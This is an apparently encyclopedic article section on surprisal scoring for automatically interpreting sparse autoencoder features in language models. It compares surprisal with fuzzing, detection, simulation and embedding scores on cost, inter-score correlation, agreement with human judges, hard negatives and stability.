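Paulo and colleagues estimated that, at 2024 prices, scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B cost $676 by fuzzing and $588 by detection. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were about $6,200 and $5,500. Embedding scoring cost about $50, because it needs only 4,000 input tokens per feature and embedding cost $0.13 per million tokens.

"Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models" gives no cost figure for surprisal scoring. The compute required depends mainly on the size of the base model, the two runs per context, and whether the software processes the shared beginning of the prompt only once. The example entries printed in the paper come to roughly 300 tokens. If the software processed them again in every run, 100 contexts would require about 70,000 tokens per feature, four times as many as detection. Reusing the shared part would reduce surprisal scoring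 to about 7,000 tokens and detection from 17,000 to about 5,000.

Surprisal scoring needs almost no generated text, which is usually more expensive than input text. But users who have to run the base model themselves pay for GPU time instead of tokens. Intervention scoring, for which the paper also gives no price, requires running the subject model as well, partly to search for the right intervention strength for each feature.

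## How well surprisal scores agree with other scores and with people

### The scores compared with one another

Paulo and colleagues compared five scores on 800 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs had 131,000 features per layer, and each explanation was tested on 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts. For each pair of scores, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both scores rank the explanations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last column below is the average of the four correlations in each row.

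| Score | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | – | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Detection | 0.73 | – | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | – | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | – | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 | – | 0.47 |

Fuzzing and simulation, which both test individual tokens, agree closely. So do embedding and surprisal, which both use the whole passage. Detection falls between the two pairs. Ordinary (Pearson) correlations give almost the same results. Surprisal's are 0.79 with embedding, 0.62 with detection, 0.32 with fuzzing and 0.14 with simulation.

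On average, simulation correlates less with the other scores (0.41) than surprisal does (0.47), although the authors remark that surprisal correlates least. Surprisal does have the lowest correlation of any score with both fuzzing and simulation.

The table also shows how little surprisal adds once a researcher has embedding scores. A partial correlation measures how far two scores x and y still agree when a third score, z, is held constant:

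r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

When embedding scores are held constant, surprisal's correlation with detection drops from 0.62 to 0.14, and its correlations with fuzzing and simulation become slightly negative, at −0.04 and −0.12. When surprisal scores are held constant, embedding still correlates with detection at 0.46. Embedding scoring needs only a 400-million-parameter model, so anyone who wants a substitute for detection that uses less compute has little reason to run a 70-billion-parameter model for surprisal instead.

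### Agreement with human judges

The conference version of the paper also compares the scores with human judgments, on 81 explanations and 700 contexts, because agreement between scores does not show which is right. The intervals below are approximate and treat the 81 explanations as a random sample.

| Score | Correlation with human judgments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
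| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 |

There are too few explanations to rank surprisal against embedding, or simulation against detection. The gap between those two pairs is better supported. The intervals for detection and surprisal overlap, but both scores cover the same explanations, so the difference between them is more certain than the overlap suggests. If the two scores correlate at 0.62 here as well, the difference is about three standard errors.

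The human judgments are noisy too. 700 contexts come to fewer than nine per explanation, which probably lowers all five correlations.

The comparison may also favor scores whose task resembles the one people did. People can judge whether a passage fits a description, but they cannot report how many nats the description changes the passage's probability by. Paulo and Belrose note that in earlier work, including this paper, the human evaluators did not do exactly the same task as the models. In their own study, people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both tried to pick which of five passages did not activate the feature. Across 56 features, human and model accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.85.

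The same study gives some independent evidence that passage-level scores agree poorly with people. Its embedding method, which compares passages with one another and uses no explanation, correlated at only 0.48 with human accuracy. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model was too small and gave too little weight to the tokens on which the feature was active. Surprisal scoring also gives those tokens too little weight.

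### Noise, fault or a different quality

Random error alone probably doesn't explain why surprisal and simulation scores have a correlation of only 0.15. Random error limits how strongly two scores can correlate, but surprisal reaches 0.79 with embedding, and simulation reaches 0.75 with fuzzing. Assuming that different scores have independent errors, surprisal and simulation could therefore reach a correlation of at least 0.79 × 0.75, or about 0.59, if they measured the same quality. Errors that several scores share, for instance because they use the same contexts, would lower this limit somewhat, but probably not to 0.15.

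A weak simulator also explains little of the low correlation between surprisal and simulation scores. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the simulation on 100 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.10. The correlations of fuzzing, detection and embedding with simulation also rose by 0.06 or 0.07, with fuzzing reaching 0.75.

The two scores must therefore depend on different things, so it matters whether what surprisal captures is worth measuring. The paper has no worked example for surprisal, but two of its embedding examples are useful because surprisal and embedding scores agree so closely.

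The first is a feature in layer 24 whose explanation is about logical operators and conjunctions. In a passage about "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation", the simulator correctly predicted activity only on "plus". The explanation was good and had a simulation score of 0.73, but its embedding score was wrongly low at 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, because the passage is about installation costs, not conjunctions.

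The explanation for one layer 16 feature mentions verbs, prepositions and adverbs that indicate movement or progression. It scored 0.74 on embedding but only 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages did mention motion, but the simulator predicted activations on the wrong words, such as "waited", and missed the real activation in "to close down". The explanation describes the passages correctly but is nearly useless for finding the token that activates the feature. Whether it deserves a high score depends on its use. It might help a researcher search for relevant text, but it would mislead one tracing which words drive the model's behavior.

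### Why surprisal may favor topics

A simple calculation suggests why surprisal sides with embedding. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a finding. Take the same noise as in the earlier example, independent normal shifts of 0.2 nats per token, which over 32 tokens add up to a standard deviation of about 1.13 nats. An explanation that lowers the loss on activating contexts by an average of Δ nats, and does nothing for the others, then has an expected score of

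AUROC = Φ(Δ / (√2 × 1.13))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If an explanation names the exact word on which a feature is active and so doubles that word's probability, the gain is 0.69 nats and the score is about 0.67. If a second explanation names only the subject of the passage and makes each of ten related words 22% more probable, the gain is just 0.2 nats per word, but it totals 2 nats and the score is about 0.89.

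Grammatical words score even lower, because they are often already easy to predict. If "to" has a probability of 60% under the default, even a perfect explanation can gain only 0.51 nats, which gives a score of about 0.63.

Fuzzing and simulation would give the first explanation a much higher score, since both test whether it identifies the right token. If an SAE has many features for single words and many for subjects, this difference alone could produce the two pairs in the correlation table. Calculating the correlations separately for the two kinds of feature would test this. So would computing the loss only on the active token and those just after it, then checking whether surprisal scores agree more closely with fuzzing scores.

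### Random and hard negatives

Using random text for the non-activating contexts increases the advantage of explanations that describe a topic. Random contexts rarely show that an explanation is too broad, and the topic alone is usually enough to tell them from activating contexts. Detection, embedding and surprisal scores may agree partly because all three use random contexts.

The previous calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a feature is active on the word "bank" in texts about finance. The vague explanation "text about finance" gains 2 nats on every financial passage, and a correct explanation that also names the word gains another 0.69 nats on passages that contain "bank".

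| Non-activating contexts | Vague explanation | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Financial text without "bank" | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The two explanations score almost equally well against random text, with a difference of 0.06. Both score lower against financial text, where the difference grows to 0.17 and the vague explanation does no better than guessing.

Delphi's embedding search for hard negatives is meant to address this problem. According to EleutherAI, turning it on also automatically switches Delphi to an explainer prompt that includes non-activating examples (up to five in the documentation's sample code) alongside the activating ones. If the score then changes, a researcher cannot tell whether the test became stricter or the explanation changed. Scoring the same saved explanations with and without hard negatives would separate the two effects.

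Texts with similar embeddings mostly share a subject, so the search may not find text that differs in some finer way. Paulo and colleagues suggest instead choosing counterexamples through other features whose decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction as that of the feature being explained. They cite earlier work in which many explanations could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbors.

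*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) develops this idea into a score. For each feature, the method finds the other features that are active on the most similar sets of texts. It then draws pairs of texts that should distinguish the feature from each of these neighbors, and counts how often a judge model rates the explanation as a better fit for the correct text. Shared explanations are common. In one set of annotations, 101 features have the explanation "plural nouns". The paper presents its score as an addition to detection, fuzzing, simulation and intervention scoring, and does not list surprisal. But the information value could easily replace the judge's rating, because the method only uses which text in a pair ranks higher.

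### Stability

Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices in the scoring pipeline affect scores more than the SAE's architecture does. Architecture accounted for at most 11% of the variance in any score they tested. It reached that maximum for detection scores on the subject model Apertus-8B, where the choice of text corpus accounted for 50%.

The reliability of detection scores (the share of variation that comes from stable differences between features) was fairly high when the explainer model changed, at 0.75 on Pythia-160M and 0.85 on Apertus-8B, but fuzzing reached only 0.30 and 0.13. When the corpus changed, reliability was 0.15 and 0.41 for detection, and 0.08 and 0.02 for fuzzing. Some features may be easier to explain in one kind of text than in another, but reliability was poor even between two general collections of text. Mean detection on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and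 0.688 across four corpora, even though the list of the ten best features could change almost completely.

These results are hard to reconcile with the human study, in which fuzzing ranked first. When examples were redrawn at random, fuzzing's reliability was 0.35 on Pythia-160M and 0.16 on Apertus-8B. A score with a reliability of 0.35 can correlate with another measurement at no more than √0.35, or 0.59, if their errors are independent. Fuzzing's correlation was 0.69 with human scores and 0.75 with simulation scores, so it was probably much more stable in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different models and chose examples differently, and either difference could explain the gap in stability.

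Van der Ben and colleagues did not test surprisal, but it involves the same choices of corpus, examples and explainer, so there is no reason to expect its scores to be unaffected by them. The number of contexts probably matters a lot. If true surprisal scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.1, the usual approximation for an AUROC near 0.7 gives a reliability across random draws of about 0.88 with 100 contexts of each kind, and about 0.41 with ten of each.

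### Careful explanations with low scores

Parkhamchuk and Payne also question whether the scores reward the explanations people would prefer. They compared three sets of explanations for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. Interpretability researchers wrote one set after testing prompts and amplifying the features. An AI agent with similar tools wrote another, and Delphi wrote the third.

| Author of the explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
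|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase was active, scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human explanations are more accurate, especially for weak activations, and that the qualifications lead the scorer to make mistakes.

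That is plausible for this example, since the longer explanation includes everything in the shorter one, but it is less certain in general. The experts wrote their explanations to meet the study's own criteria, and an explanation that a capable model cannot apply may also be hard for a person to use. Claude Haiku 4.5 did all the scoring, and a stronger scorer might handle the qualifications better.

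The human explanations scored only slightly lower on embedding. Surprisal scores usually agree with embedding scores, so surprisal scoring might have penalized these explanations less than detection did. The "so far" explanation should score well on surprisal because it contains the words the scorer has to predict. But Parkhamchuk and Payne did not run surprisal scoring, and the nearly identical embedding scores could also mean that embedding scoring cannot distinguish between these explanations.

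### Use since 2024

Surprisal scoring has been little used, even by its developers. When Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing explanations, they used fuzzing, detection and embedding, which they considered quick to compute and easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose's follow-up compares its new methods with fuzzing and detection, but not with surprisal.

The software reflects the same preference. Delphi's starter command doesn't run surprisal scoring. The command in EleutherAI's earlier instructions didn't either; it ran fuzzing and detection. The setup notes for Neuronpedia's Delphi-based scoring server, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, mention the embedding scorer but not surprisal.

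Neuronpedia also publishes fuzzing results. Its *eleuther_fuzz* page describes the score as the average of the accuracy on activating and non-activating contexts, with 100 of each. The stored GPT-2 runs that Chen examined used only 20 activating examples and five non-activating ones, so misclassifying one non-activating example lowers the score by ten percentage points.

Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation, and if swapping in another feature's explanation lowers the score to that rule's level or below. The second test would suit surprisal scoring well. Paulo and colleagues ran a similar test with random explanations, which had a median of 0.51 on fuzzing, detection and embedding, almost exactly what guessing would give. They list no such figure for surprisal, where the wording of the default could push the result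 away from 0.5.
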